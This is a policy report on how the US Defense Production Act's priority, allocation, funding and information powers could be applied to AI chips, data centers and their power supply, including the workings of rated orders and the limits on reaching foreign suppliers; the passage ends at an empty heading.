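# Emergency Industrial Powers and AI: What the Defense Production Act Could Do for Chips, Data Centers and Power

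## The law and the supply chain it would act on

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a United States law that lets the president direct private industry, pay it to expand, and gather information from it for national defense. Administrations of both parties have used it for goods including missiles, vaccines and baby formula, and since 2023 it has also been used for artificial intelligence. Training and running large AI models requires computing capacity, or "compute", which depends on specialized chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity. A government that wanted more compute could pay the going price and wait its turn like any other customer. This report examines what the government could order instead, and whether doing so would bring the capacity any sooner.

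### Five powers that go by one name

People who talk of "invoking the DPA" may mean any of five powers, some of which are not in the DPA. To see how these powers differ, suppose a factory makes large transformers, which step the grid's voltage down to a level a data center can use. It makes ten a year and has orders for thirty.

With a *priority*, the government places a "rated order", a contract that the factory must by law fill ahead of unrated ones. Some other customer, perhaps a utility replacing a burnt-out unit, waits longer, and the plant still makes ten transformers. With *allocation*, officials ration the output, for example by allowing data centers six of the ten, utilities three and the Navy one. With *funding*, the government offers a loan, a grant or a promise to buy to persuade the owner to add a second production line. Output rises once the line is running, which may take years.

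The other two powers are preemption and requisition. Under *preemption*, federal law displaces state law where the two conflict. If a county refuses a permit for the substation, the transformer sits unused in a yard, and a federal override would put it into service sooner. No title of the DPA deals with permits as such, and it is disputed whether an order under the act can override state law anyway. Under *requisition*, the government takes the transformers, or the whole plant, and pays compensation. Congress has repealed the DPA title that covered requisition.

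Only funding adds to the number of transformers, but the other powers can still help AI, because a country's compute is limited by whichever part is scarcest. If finished chips sit idle because a data center lacks a transformer, redirecting one from a housing development increases working compute, though the housing then goes without it. Moving chips from one cloud company to another does not change the national total, but it may determine which company finishes its next model first.

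### What remains of the 1950 act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of the act's seven original titles survive (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Congress dropped the other four, which dealt with requisition, wages and prices, labor disputes, and credit.

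Title I contains the act's priority and allocation powers. Under section 101(a), the president may require companies to accept contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them before any others. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on the same ground. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a new regulation on energy orders, reproduces this language. The word "services" is broad enough to extend these powers beyond physical chips to rented computing. The section exempts employment contracts, so the government could move a chip order ahead of others but could not use Title I to assign engineers to it.

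Section 101(b) bars officials from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless they first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Section 101(c) separately allows priorities and allocations for materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies, provided that those inputs are scarce, critical and essential and that the energy work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order.

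Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to companies that expand production. The president must normally issue a written finding, called a presidential determination, before spending the money. Only American, Canadian, British and Australian businesses are eligible, which excludes a memory plant in South Korea or a chip plant in Taiwan. Title VII contains the definitions and also lets the government demand information from businesses, sponsor voluntary agreements that give cooperating competitors a defense against antitrust claims, and block certain foreign acquisitions.

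### Who can issue an order

The act gives its powers to the president, but cabinet secretaries exercise most of them. In Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, President Obama divided the Title I powers among departments by resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Health and Human Services for medical supplies, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Energy for energy. Commerce is responsible for everything else, including chips, servers and construction materials. The Commerce regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, governs most rated orders.

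However, the 2012 order also requires a written determination that a program promotes national defense before a department can use its authority over a resource to support it. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for nearly all others. A data center for the armed forces would thus need a determination from Defense, and Commerce would handle the order for its chips. A data center with civilian customers would also need a determination, most likely from Homeland Security, and a legal challenge to a civilian AI program would probably begin there.

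President Trump loosened the arrangement for energy twice in 2026. The first order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), dated March 13, let the Secretary of Energy use the section 101(c) power independently of the Secretary of Commerce. It also removed a possible source of delay by letting agency heads use powers already delegated to them without first sending the president a recommendation under the 2025 energy emergency.

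The second order, dated September 8, has the same title. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of the Interior energy powers alongside the Secretary of Energy, and allows the Secretaries of the Interior, Commerce and Energy to each use section 101(c) without the others. Disputes between departments over energy go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and also to the National Security Council if they involve military operations or defense infrastructure. Interior then wrote its regulation, largely adopting the Energy Department's existing procedures. It scheduled the rule to be published and take effect on December 4, 2026, with public comments to follow.

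These changes don't mention AI, but they make it easier to use the law for an AI project's power equipment than for its chips. Three departments can now, on their own authority, put equipment orders for a power plant ahead of other customers' orders if they can make the energy findings. Priority orders for accelerators (specialized AI chips such as GPUs) still have to go through Commerce and a sponsoring department. One drawback of the new arrangement is that two secretaries may want the same factory's next slot for different projects, and the council would have to settle the dispute.

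### How far "national defense" stretches

In 1950, "national defense" roughly meant the armed forces, the atomic energy program and military aid to allies. Congress has since widened the definition several times. The definition in Section 702 of the act now covers military and energy production or construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign nations for military purposes or critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and, since a 2003 amendment, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

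The 2003 addition is the most important one for cloud computing, the business of renting out computing from large data centers. The act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their degradation or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, which expressly includes economic security and public health. Hospitals, banks and federal agencies run on the data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and losing a large group of those data centers would plausibly have that effect. If a storm or an attack knocked out such a group, the government would have a good case for prioritizing orders for replacement servers and transformers.

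A new data center for training a company's next model is a harder case. Nobody depends on it yet, so its absence has no debilitating effect, and the statute refers to protecting and restoring infrastructure, not enlarging it. Government lawyers could argue that existing services need spare capacity to be secure, or that the armed forces will use the model, which would bring the project under military production or a "directly related activity". They might also leave AI out of the argument and rely on the data center's power supply. A gas plant beside the data center is energy production on any reading, and an order that speeds up the plant would also speed up the data center.

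Critics think this elasticity is the law's main fault. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime statute that has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. The record partly supports this complaint. The Biden administration used Title III for clean energy technologies, over the objections of some members of Congress, and the second Trump administration has used it for minerals and natural gas. One Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing to the definition. But some members also urged the first Trump administration to invoke the act faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service, and that was not a military emergency either.

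The definition would probably not stop a determined president from acting on AI. It would affect how officials described the project, which department sponsored it, and how vulnerable the order was in court. A program tied to military users or to electricity would be easier to defend legally than one whose stated aim was to help American companies win a commercial race.

### An expiry date that keeps moving

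Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has always attached an end date and has extended provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950. The 2018 extension expired on September 30, 2025, at the start of a 43-day government shutdown, and the act lapsed.

The lapse ended on November 12, when President Trump signed a spending law, H.R. 5371, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law* (2025). That law revived the DPA until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense authorization act. The next extension came early because both parties wanted to avoid another shutdown before the midterm elections. The Senate passed a stopgap spending bill by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, and the House agreed by 370 to 48 on September 1, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

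Section 2004 of that bill, H.R. 6500, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a) of the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Under that law, most DPA powers end on December 11, a week after Interior's new rule is scheduled to be published. By the time he signed it, Congress had moved the expiration date three times in under ten months, and it may have moved it again since.

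If the act lapses, the government can no longer issue new orders under Title I, make new commitments under Title III or demand information under Title VII. Contracts and guarantees it signed before the lapse remain in force. Four sections also stay in effect because they have no end date: the ban on using the act to impose wage or price controls without congressional authorization, the protection from liability for companies that comply with DPA orders, the provision for voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign acquisitions.

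The previous lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The government kept military orders moving under older statutes, including a section of the Selective Service Act. Because those statutes concern supplies for the armed forces, they would be little help to a civilian AI program, and a lapse would disrupt such a program more than it would a missile program.

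Short extensions also weaken the powers before they expire. A transformer or a chip plant takes years to build, and a company that dislikes an order may reasonably ask whether the authority behind it will exist in two weeks. Congress has usually renewed the powers in time, so a more likely problem than a lapse is hesitation by the agencies that would have to staff a program and the companies that would have to plan around it.

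### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced in February 2026. It would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, but by August 13 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

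The bill's best-known feature is a limit on Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the president to use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If that is right, a rated order for AI chips would have to address one of these emergencies, which present law does not require.

The wording better fits a narrower reading. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which limits the government's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An ordinary rated order moves one contract ahead of others without controlling general distribution. On this reading, the government could still put a military laboratory's accelerators at the front of the queue in normal times. A national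 scheme for rationing accelerators would need an emergency and would have to end after a year, unless the president told Congress that up to 180 more days were essential. The sponsors may have meant more, though, and a court might consider what they said about it.

Even the broader version would bind a president less than it seems to, because the president alone decides whether to declare a national emergency. A national energy emergency has been in force since January 20, 2025, and an order for power equipment could rely on it immediately. An order for chips would need a more inventive link to that emergency, or a new declaration.

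The bill would also affect ordinary rated orders for chips. It strikes "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to deem a priority necessary to national defense, not merely appropriate. The stricter wording would give a company more grounds to contest an order, although the president would still make the initial judgment. Energy orders under section 101(c) have their own test, which would not change.

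Other provisions of the bill loosen the law. Agencies could waive their own priority regulations to buy critical technologies faster. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, still less than the price of one high-end AI server. The DPA Fund could carry over up to $2 billion in unspent money each year, up from $750 million, and officials other than the president could make the findings needed to release money from it. The government could also take stakes of less than 15 percent in companies. These provisions would push the act toward regular use in industrial policy more than they would confine it to emergencies.

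### From chip design to electricity

An AI data center depends on a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and others design accelerators, mostly in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading ones, mainly in Taiwan but also at newer plants in Arizona. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most HBM, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. Packaging plants, largely in Taiwan, join the processor and memory into one unit, and contract manufacturers in Asia, Mexico and the United States build these units into servers. On site, the data center needs land, a building, cooling, electricity from the grid or local turbines, and transformers and switchgear, many of which are imported.

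A DPA order binds people and companies within American jurisdiction, which covers the supply chain very unevenly. Washington can give orders to Nvidia, Micron, a construction firm in Ohio or the utility that serves it, but not to a fabrication plant in Taiwan or a memory plant in South Korea, whatever priority the contract has under American law. The act is therefore strongest at the two ends of the chain, where companies design chips and where they install them, and weakest in the middle, where the chips are made.

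## How a priority-rated order changes who gets chips first

A rated order is a purchase contract with a short code that requires the seller to meet the delivery date even if other customers have to wait. The government uses this DPA power more than any other, and could apply it to chips with the least preparation. How much an AI project would gain depends on the details of the Commerce Department's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), some of which are awkward for anyone buying servers.

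### Who may issue one, and what it must contain

Every rated order supports an "approved program", one for which Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has already issued a written determination. Commerce lets certain agencies rate their own purchases for such programs. The Department of Defense, for example, can rate orders for aircraft, ships and military electronics, and the Department of Energy can do the same for atomic energy work. A company that receives a rated order must then rate the orders it places with suppliers to fill it. Anyone else needs specific permission from Commerce or an authorized agency to rate an order.

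The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* regulation, in the eCFR's September 2025 version, requires a rated order to include a priority rating such as DO-A7, a specific delivery date, an authorized person's signature, and a statement that it is a rated order certified for national defense use. DO or DX gives the level of priority, and the remaining characters identify the program, such as A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment. DX orders take preference over DO orders, and both take preference over unrated orders. The program symbol does not affect priority, so a DO order for radar has the same standing as a DO order for ammunition.

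A seller has to rearrange its schedule for a rated order only if it would otherwise miss the order's delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. The buyer may not use a rating to get goods earlier than it needs them, or to get more than it needs. An agency that wants 5,000 accelerators for a building that opens in June, for example, has no right to receive them in January.

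### Accepting, refusing and rescheduling

A seller must normally accept a rated order. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must explain any refusal in writing. For emergency preparedness orders, the buyer can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or 6 hours once it has struck. The seller may not charge a rated customer more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. This could save the rated buyer a good deal of money in a shortage, when other buyers may be offering extra for an early slot.

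A factory that cannot fill a rated order by the requested date must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot refuse because its schedule is full of unrated or lower-rated work. A new DO order cannot displace a DO or DX order that the factory has already accepted, and a new DX order cannot displace an earlier DX order.

In other cases, a seller may choose whether to refuse a rated order, and several of these could matter for AI hardware. The seller may turn away a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or a private buyer that makes the same item. It may also refuse an order for an item or service it does not supply to anyone, a ground that became important in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

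A company may refuse a rated order for goods it makes only for its own use if it has filled no outside orders for them in the past two years. This rule covers the AI chips that some cloud companies design for their own data centers. A company that has sold some of these goods must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold over those two years, whichever is greater. Commerce can override any of the optional refusals.

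After accepting a DO order, the seller delays unrated orders only when necessary to deliver the DO order on time. This applies even to goods that are half finished or ready for delivery, so a rated buyer could receive servers that were about to ship to somebody else. When two accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If those dates match, the seller fills the order it received first.

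### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company that receives a rated order must put the same rating on its orders for the parts it needs. Without this rule, a server maker with a rated order could still wait a year for accelerators. The eCFR text gives the example of a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, which must also put DO-A3 on its order for the semiconductors that go into it. If the Pentagon bought a server as military electronics, the server maker would send a DO-A7 order to Nvidia, and Nvidia would send DO-A7 orders to its own suppliers. The rating has no legal force over suppliers outside the United States.

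If three suppliers in a row each took the full 15 working days to accept a rated order and pass it on, nine weeks would go by before the last one had agreed to it. A company that cannot buy parts in time must use whatever it has in stock, and it then has 90 days to place a DO-rated order for replacements. Companies may leave the rating off orders below $125,000, or below half the federal "simplified acquisition threshold" if that is higher, as long as they can get timely delivery without it. This exception covers purchases such as screws and cables but would rarely cover a rack of AI servers.

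When a delivery stalls, the parties can request special priorities assistance. Under the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, the request goes first to the contracting officer or to Commerce, usually on Form BIS-999. The applicant must show an urgent need and a reasonable effort to solve the problem alone. Officials can then help find a supplier, check how urgent an order is, or settle a conflict between two rated customers. If all parties agree on a schedule, Commerce can record it in a letter of understanding. Otherwise, it can issue a directive, an instruction to a particular company that takes precedence even over a DX order.

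### Penalties, and protection from other customers

Willful disobedience is a crime, punishable under the DPA by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Selective Service Act, which Commerce can also use for military orders, allows a fine of up to $50,000 and up to three years in prison. These fines would not deter a company that sells thousands of servers, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also seek an injunction, which is probably more useful to an agency that wants the chips delivered.

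A company that suffers exceptional hardship from an order can ask Commerce for an exception, and Commerce has 25 working days to respond. Unless Commerce grants interim relief, the company must keep complying while it waits for a decision and during any appeal, so the rated customer might already have the goods by the time the supplier wins.

A supplier that fills a rated order first breaks its delivery promises to the customers it delays. Under Section 707 of the DPA, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the law, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that paid for delivery in April and receives its servers in July therefore has no claim against the server maker for the delay the rated order caused.

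Courts have read the protection broadly. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military work had taken engines and parts. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976 and accepted that even informal government pressure to put military orders first could excuse a delay. A supplier would still have to show that the priority caused the delay, so a rating that arrived after an accelerator shipment was already running late would not excuse that earlier delay.

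Section 707 protects suppliers from customers' claims but does not entitle anyone to money from the government. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies for settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide the companies had made under rated orders. Customers who lose their places in the queue get no compensation under the section either. A rating can therefore impose large private costs that do not appear in the federal budget.

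### Hundreds of thousands of orders a year

Rated orders are routine at the Department of Defense, which has for years estimated that it places about 300,000 of them annually. Standard federal contract forms have a box for the rating. Nearly all the orders are DO. The department keeps DX for a short list of programs, chiefly in nuclear forces and missile defense, and only the secretary or deputy secretary can add to it. One of them might agree to add an AI program, but it would then compete for parts on equal terms with other DX programs, such as ballistic missile submarines.

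Most suppliers comply without resisting, and many would have delivered on time without the rating. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, wrote in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that in over a decade it had issued no administrative subpoenas, demands for information, inspection authorizations or allocation orders under the DPAS. By August 2026, however, it had issued an allocation order for battery and tungsten scrap, according to *BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap* (2026).

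The record of routine rated orders is good evidence that a rated order for military AI servers would work administratively, but weaker evidence about a large civilian program. Most rated orders go to companies that expect defense work, and each one usually displaces little. An order for a large share of a year's accelerators would upset some of the richest companies in the world, and they would have strong reason to test the regulation's limits in court.

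### What a rating does to a queue

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month and has a backlog of unrated orders for 1,200 units. A new customer orders 300 units. If that order went to the back of the queue, the factory would finish it in month 15, after 12 months on the backlog and three on the order itself.

Suppose the order carries a DO rating and a required delivery date at the end of month 3. The factory makes those 300 units first. Every waiting customer's order is delayed by three months, and the last of the old backlog finishes in month 15. The rated customer receives its order a year sooner than it would have without the rating, but the factory's total output does not change.

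| New order for 300 units | It finishes in | Effect on the 1,200-unit backlog | Total output by month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | Month 15 | None | 1,500 |
| Rated, due in month 3 | Month 3 | All 1,200 units are three months late | 1,500 |
| Rated, due in month 9 | Month 9 | First 600 on time, last 600 three months late | 1,500 |

If the rated order is due in month 9, the factory can work on the old backlog for six months, spend three on the rated order, and then return to the backlog, so only half of the waiting units are late. A buyer who asks for an earlier date as a precaution does much more damage to other customers, which is presumably why the regulation forbids buyers to ask for goods before they need them.

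Measured in unit-months, the gains and losses cancel out exactly. With a month-3 date, 300 units arrive 12 months early, a gain of 3,600 unit-months, and 1,200 units arrive three months late, a loss of 3,600. The three-month delay is proportionally larger for customers near the front of the queue. A customer due in month 3 now waits until month 6, twice as long, while the customer at the back waits 15 months instead of 12.

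If another agency places a DO order for 300 units, also due in month 3, the factory must refuse that date and offer month 6. If the second order were rated DX, it would take months 1 to 3, push the first rated customer to month 6, and leave the unrated customers six months late. With enough rated orders, the rating mainly determines which rated customers wait, and rationing may become the better tool.

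The example assumes that the factory cannot make more than 100 units a month, whatever parts it has. If a memory shortage were limiting its output instead, the rating could get it the memory it needed for the rated units, and its output might rise. Another manufacturer would get less memory, and its output would fall. The national effect would depend on what that manufacturer made. If it made gaming consoles, the country would have more AI hardware and fewer consoles, but if it made accelerators, the total amount of AI hardware would stay about the same.

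Rated orders may delay chips for some buyers the government would not wish to harm. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, proposes using priorities to buy chips for a government-run cloud, but also cites a Government Accountability Office warning that defense priorities in a chip shortage could come at the expense of companies that make lifesaving medical equipment. A rating has no built-in exception for these companies, so they would have to obtain their own rating or ask Commerce for relief.

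### Servers, cloud capacity and buildings

Accelerators and servers are the simplest case. They are "materials" under the regulation, and an agency with an approved program can order them just as it orders radar sets. The regulation's list of defense programs has no separate entry for AI, but military AI servers would fit fairly easily under electronic and communications equipment. The server maker would have to extend the rating to its orders for accelerators, since the accelerators become a physical part of the finished product.

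A priority-rated order can also cover cloud capacity, because Title I applies to services. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the government's power to go first in line for an existing AI service well established, and notes that agencies regularly use priorities for software and information technology. This could be the fastest use of a rated order, because the machines already exist, whereas new servers would have to be built first. A provider could in principle free capacity within days by moving unrated customers off its machines, and section 707 would protect it if they complained.

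However, renting and buying affect the supply chain differently. Suppose an agency places a rated order for a year's use of 10,000 accelerators and the cloud company has none to spare. The company probably cannot extend that rating to its own order for new servers without requesting separate authority. A rated order does not automatically extend to "production equipment", which the regulation defines as long-lived capital equipment costing $2,500 or more that a company uses to make goods or furnish services. Servers that the company keeps to provide its cloud service probably fit that definition. The eCFR text lists "computers when not used as production items" among the things for which officials may grant the separate authority.

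Whether the agency buys or rents the chips could therefore affect the delivery date. If it bought the same 10,000 accelerators outright, the rating would pass to Nvidia without further permission, but if it rented them, somebody would first have to file a form requesting Commerce's approval. Commerce could presumably approve the request quickly for a program it favored, but a cloud company could not count on that when it signed the contract.

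When a construction project has a rating, the contractor can rate orders for things that become part of it, such as transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, but not for sand, gravel, crushed stone or raw copper unless Commerce takes official action. A contractor could thus get priority for finished copper cable, but the cable maker could not demand priority for the copper. The contractor would need separate authority from Commerce or another authorized agency to rate orders for construction machinery, as would a chipmaker that wanted priority for new production tools. Ratings for tools deserve more attention than they get because they could bring a new production line into service earlier and eventually raise output, though another factory might receive its tools late.

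A commercial data center that serves no agency starts without a rated order, and the definition of national defense does not clearly entitle it to one. But private companies have used priority ratings before without an agency as their customer. In the 2022 baby formula shortage, President Biden invoked Title I on the ground that the shortage threatened critical infrastructure, in that case the food supply. The Department of Health and Human Services then let the formula makers Abbott and Reckitt put priority ratings on orders for supplies such as sugar and filters. Dodge argues that a president could apply the same reasoning to a GPU shortage.

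The analogy is partly valid but loose. Babies needed the formula immediately, and the country had recently had enough of it. An AI company, by contrast, would want more chips than it has ever owned, and its rivals could argue just as strongly that they need the same chips.

Dodge also writes that the president must first make the findings on scarcity and civilian hardship in section 101(b). The Congressional Research Service also describes them as a general condition for using Title I. The DPAS rules support a narrower view, because they require the findings before Commerce controls a material's general distribution but not for ordinary rated orders. Long practice also supports this view, since about 300,000 rated orders are placed each year and no president makes a scarcity finding for each one. The findings would strengthen the legal basis for a civilian GPU program, but a military order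 for servers could probably proceed without them.

A priority rating also doesn't provide funding. The stopgap spending law signed in September bars the use of defense funds to start new production while the law is in effect, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A new military program could therefore have to wait for an appropriation even if it had a signed determination and a willing supplier.

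### Could a private lab rate its own orders?

A private AI lab with a rated government contract would have to rate its orders for the materials and services it needed to fill that contract, and it could request authority to rate its orders for computers. It could not use the rating for the rest of its business. If the lab wanted 10,000 servers and needed 1,000 of them for a military contract, it could put them all on one purchase order, but it would have to mark the 1,000 separately, and the supplier could give priority only to those.

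This division is harder when the contract is for training a model. A large training run uses a whole cluster of accelerators at once, so a lab could say that it needed all 10,000 servers to produce the model the armed forces had ordered. It might then sell the same model to the public. The regulation has no formula for splitting up such a product. Officials would have to decide how much of the cluster the military program required, and a generous estimate would give the lab a large lead over competitors still waiting for hardware.

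A lab without a rated contract could apply to Commerce for authority to rate particular orders. The application must support an approved program, so a lab with a civilian project would probably have to persuade Homeland Security first. Under the rules on special priorities assistance, officials may turn down applicants seeking a competitive advantage or a better price, such as a lab that wants chips only to finish its next model before a rival. The lab would need to cite a public purpose, such as defending government networks, and explain why ordinary purchasing could not meet the deadline.

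Commerce can let a company place rated orders before it has won a rated contract. The company needs a sponsoring agency and must bear the cost of cancelling the orders if the contract never comes. Commerce considers how likely the contract is, how the orders would affect suppliers and other programs, whether the company is the only source, and how long the item takes to make. The long production time for accelerators would count in the company's favor. The procedure could save months for a lab that was close to signing a large defense contract, though the lab would risk considerable cancellation costs if it ordered tens of thousands of accelerators.

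Private developers have an easier route for electricity projects. Under section 101(c), a company can apply for priority on scarce equipment even if neither it nor its customers have any connection to the armed forces. The DPAS describes a joint procedure in which the Energy Department assesses the project and the Commerce Department checks whether the equipment is scarce, using measures such as lead times and factory utilization. Under President Trump's September 2026 order, however, the Interior and Energy departments can each use certain DPA energy powers independently. A data center developer with an on-site gas plant could seek priority for turbines and transformers, but could not use section 101(c) to seek it for the servers they would power.

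The energy route may also better survive a lapse of the DPA. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's analysis, agencies could arguably still place rated orders during a lapse under framework contracts that they had already rated. That would help an agency that had signed such a contract for cloud services before the lapse, but not one that still needed a new contract. A 1975 energy law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*, preserves the president's authority under section 101(c), as it stood that year, after the DPA expires, unless Congress expressly decides otherwise. That version covered materials and equipment but not services. On that wording, the government could still give priority to a data center's turbines after it had lost the power to issue new rated contracts for the center's chips.

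## Chips and memory made abroad, and the shortages of 2021 to 2026

Most of the suppliers that would receive a rating from Nvidia are in Taiwan and South Korea, where priority ratings have "no legal authority", according to the eCFR text. TSMC might honor a rating to please a large customer, but it could legally ignore it.

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the DPA's priority section has no such provision. An order to a foreign company would be hard to enforce anyway, because a federal judge can punish a company only if it has people or property within the court's reach. A foreign factory that obeyed could also owe damages for delaying other customers, a risk that an American factory does not run. If SK Hynix delayed a Japanese customer's memory to serve the Pentagon, section 707 of the DPA might defeat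 the customer's claim in California, but a court in Seoul or Tokyo would have no duty to apply that section.

### One accelerator, from design to delivery

The table follows an Nvidia accelerator on its way to a data center in Texas and marks where a US rated order has force.

| Stage | Main companies and places | Does a US rated order bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | Nvidia, California | Yes |
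| Processor fabrication | TSMC, mostly Taiwan, some Arizona | Only in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, mainly Taiwan and Japan | Not the Korean plants; Micron is an American seller |
| Packaging | TSMC, mostly Taiwan | Not in Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, in Taiwan, Mexico and Texas | Only at US plants |
| Installation | Builders and utilities, Texas | Yes |

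TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and it makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced processors. American plants made almost none of these in 2022, but a 2024 industry forecast put the US share of the most advanced capacity at 28 percent by 2032. TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024 and had made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators by October 2025. Those early wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so even if the factory had filled a rated order on time, the wafers would have left American jurisdiction before they became usable chips. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that it plans to open in 2028.

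Memory is even more concentrated abroad. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had a little under 60 percent of revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Samsung and Micron had a little over 20 percent each. Micron is based in Idaho, but its HBM comes mainly from Asian plants, and it does not expect its first new Idaho factory to produce memory until 2027. A Defense Production Act order would bind Micron, which decides who gets its memory, but the Taiwanese or Japanese government could still stop a shipment.

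The same is true of Nvidia, so the foreign stages are less of an obstacle than they appear in the table. Suppose Nvidia receives 500,000 accelerators a quarter from Taiwan, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 20,000. That is 4 percent of the quarter's supply, so Nvidia can fill the order from the first chips to arrive, and TSMC doesn't need to change anything. The government would need cooperation from Taiwanese manufacturers only if it wanted more accelerators than Nvidia was already due to receive, or wanted them in servers that a Taiwanese assembler had promised to someone else. Territorial limits therefore matter much less when the government wants to be served first than when it wants foreign factories to make more.

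For the second purpose, a rating may be more useful on orders that foreign companies place with American suppliers. The DPAS lets a company in a foreign country apply for priority on goods it buys in the United States, if the goods support an approved program and American officials endorse the request. A Taiwanese or Korean chip plant waiting for etching machines from California could in principle receive them sooner. The U.S. government can order the American toolmaker to serve the plant first, though it cannot order the plant to make more chips. Other buyers of the machines, possibly including a chip plant in Ohio, would then have to wait longer.

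### Security of supply arrangements

The official substitute for a binding order abroad is a security of supply arrangement, a bilateral agreement that lets each country's defense ministry ask companies in the other for priority. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, lists 18 such countries, including South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Canada has a similar agreement with the Commerce Department. The August 2026 DPAS text omits Germany and India from its list, but this makes no legal difference because the list is "purely informational", according to a 2015 Federal Register notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *update to list of countries* (2015).

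The United States makes a stronger commitment than its partners do. When Estonia joined, the Department of Defense explained that the United States would provide assurances under the DPAS, while Estonian companies would voluntarily agree to make "every reasonable effort" to give American orders priority. A foreign ministry whose request Washington approves can get a rated order that binds an American supplier, but the Pentagon gets only a voluntary effort from foreign companies in return. If a foreign company has not signed its country's code of conduct, the Pentagon can go through that country's defense ministry to ask the company to sign or to help with a particular order.

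The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) notes that the arrangements are not legally binding, and that a foreign company could benefit from preferred access to American suppliers and then fail to fill an American request in an emergency. The report suggests that Congress could discourage this by temporarily suspending the arrangement with that company's country. The threat might work against a country that buys many American weapons, but suspension would also cut off the Pentagon's own channel for requests during a shortage.

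South Korea, which makes most HBM, has an arrangement, but the Department of War's table shows no Korean code of conduct and no participating Korean companies. The table links to both for the Netherlands, Italy and several other countries. A request for memory from SK Hynix or Samsung would probably have to go through the Korean defense ministry, which has no obvious authority over a commercial memory contract.

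Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates and packages most accelerators, is still not on the Department of War's list of security of supply arrangements. The annual defense bill that Congress finished in December 2025 required the department to brief lawmakers on its progress toward a security of supply agreement and other defense trade agreements with Taiwan, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA pushes Pentagon to establish joint drone and counter-drone program with Taiwan*. President Trump signed the bill on December 18, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the first briefing was due by mid-June 2026.

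The agreements cover only the Pentagon's contracts, subcontracts and orders, so even perfect ones would do little for a commercial data center. A civilian AI program would have to bargain like any other buyer or persuade the government to apply pressure in some other way.

### Pressure on companies and governments

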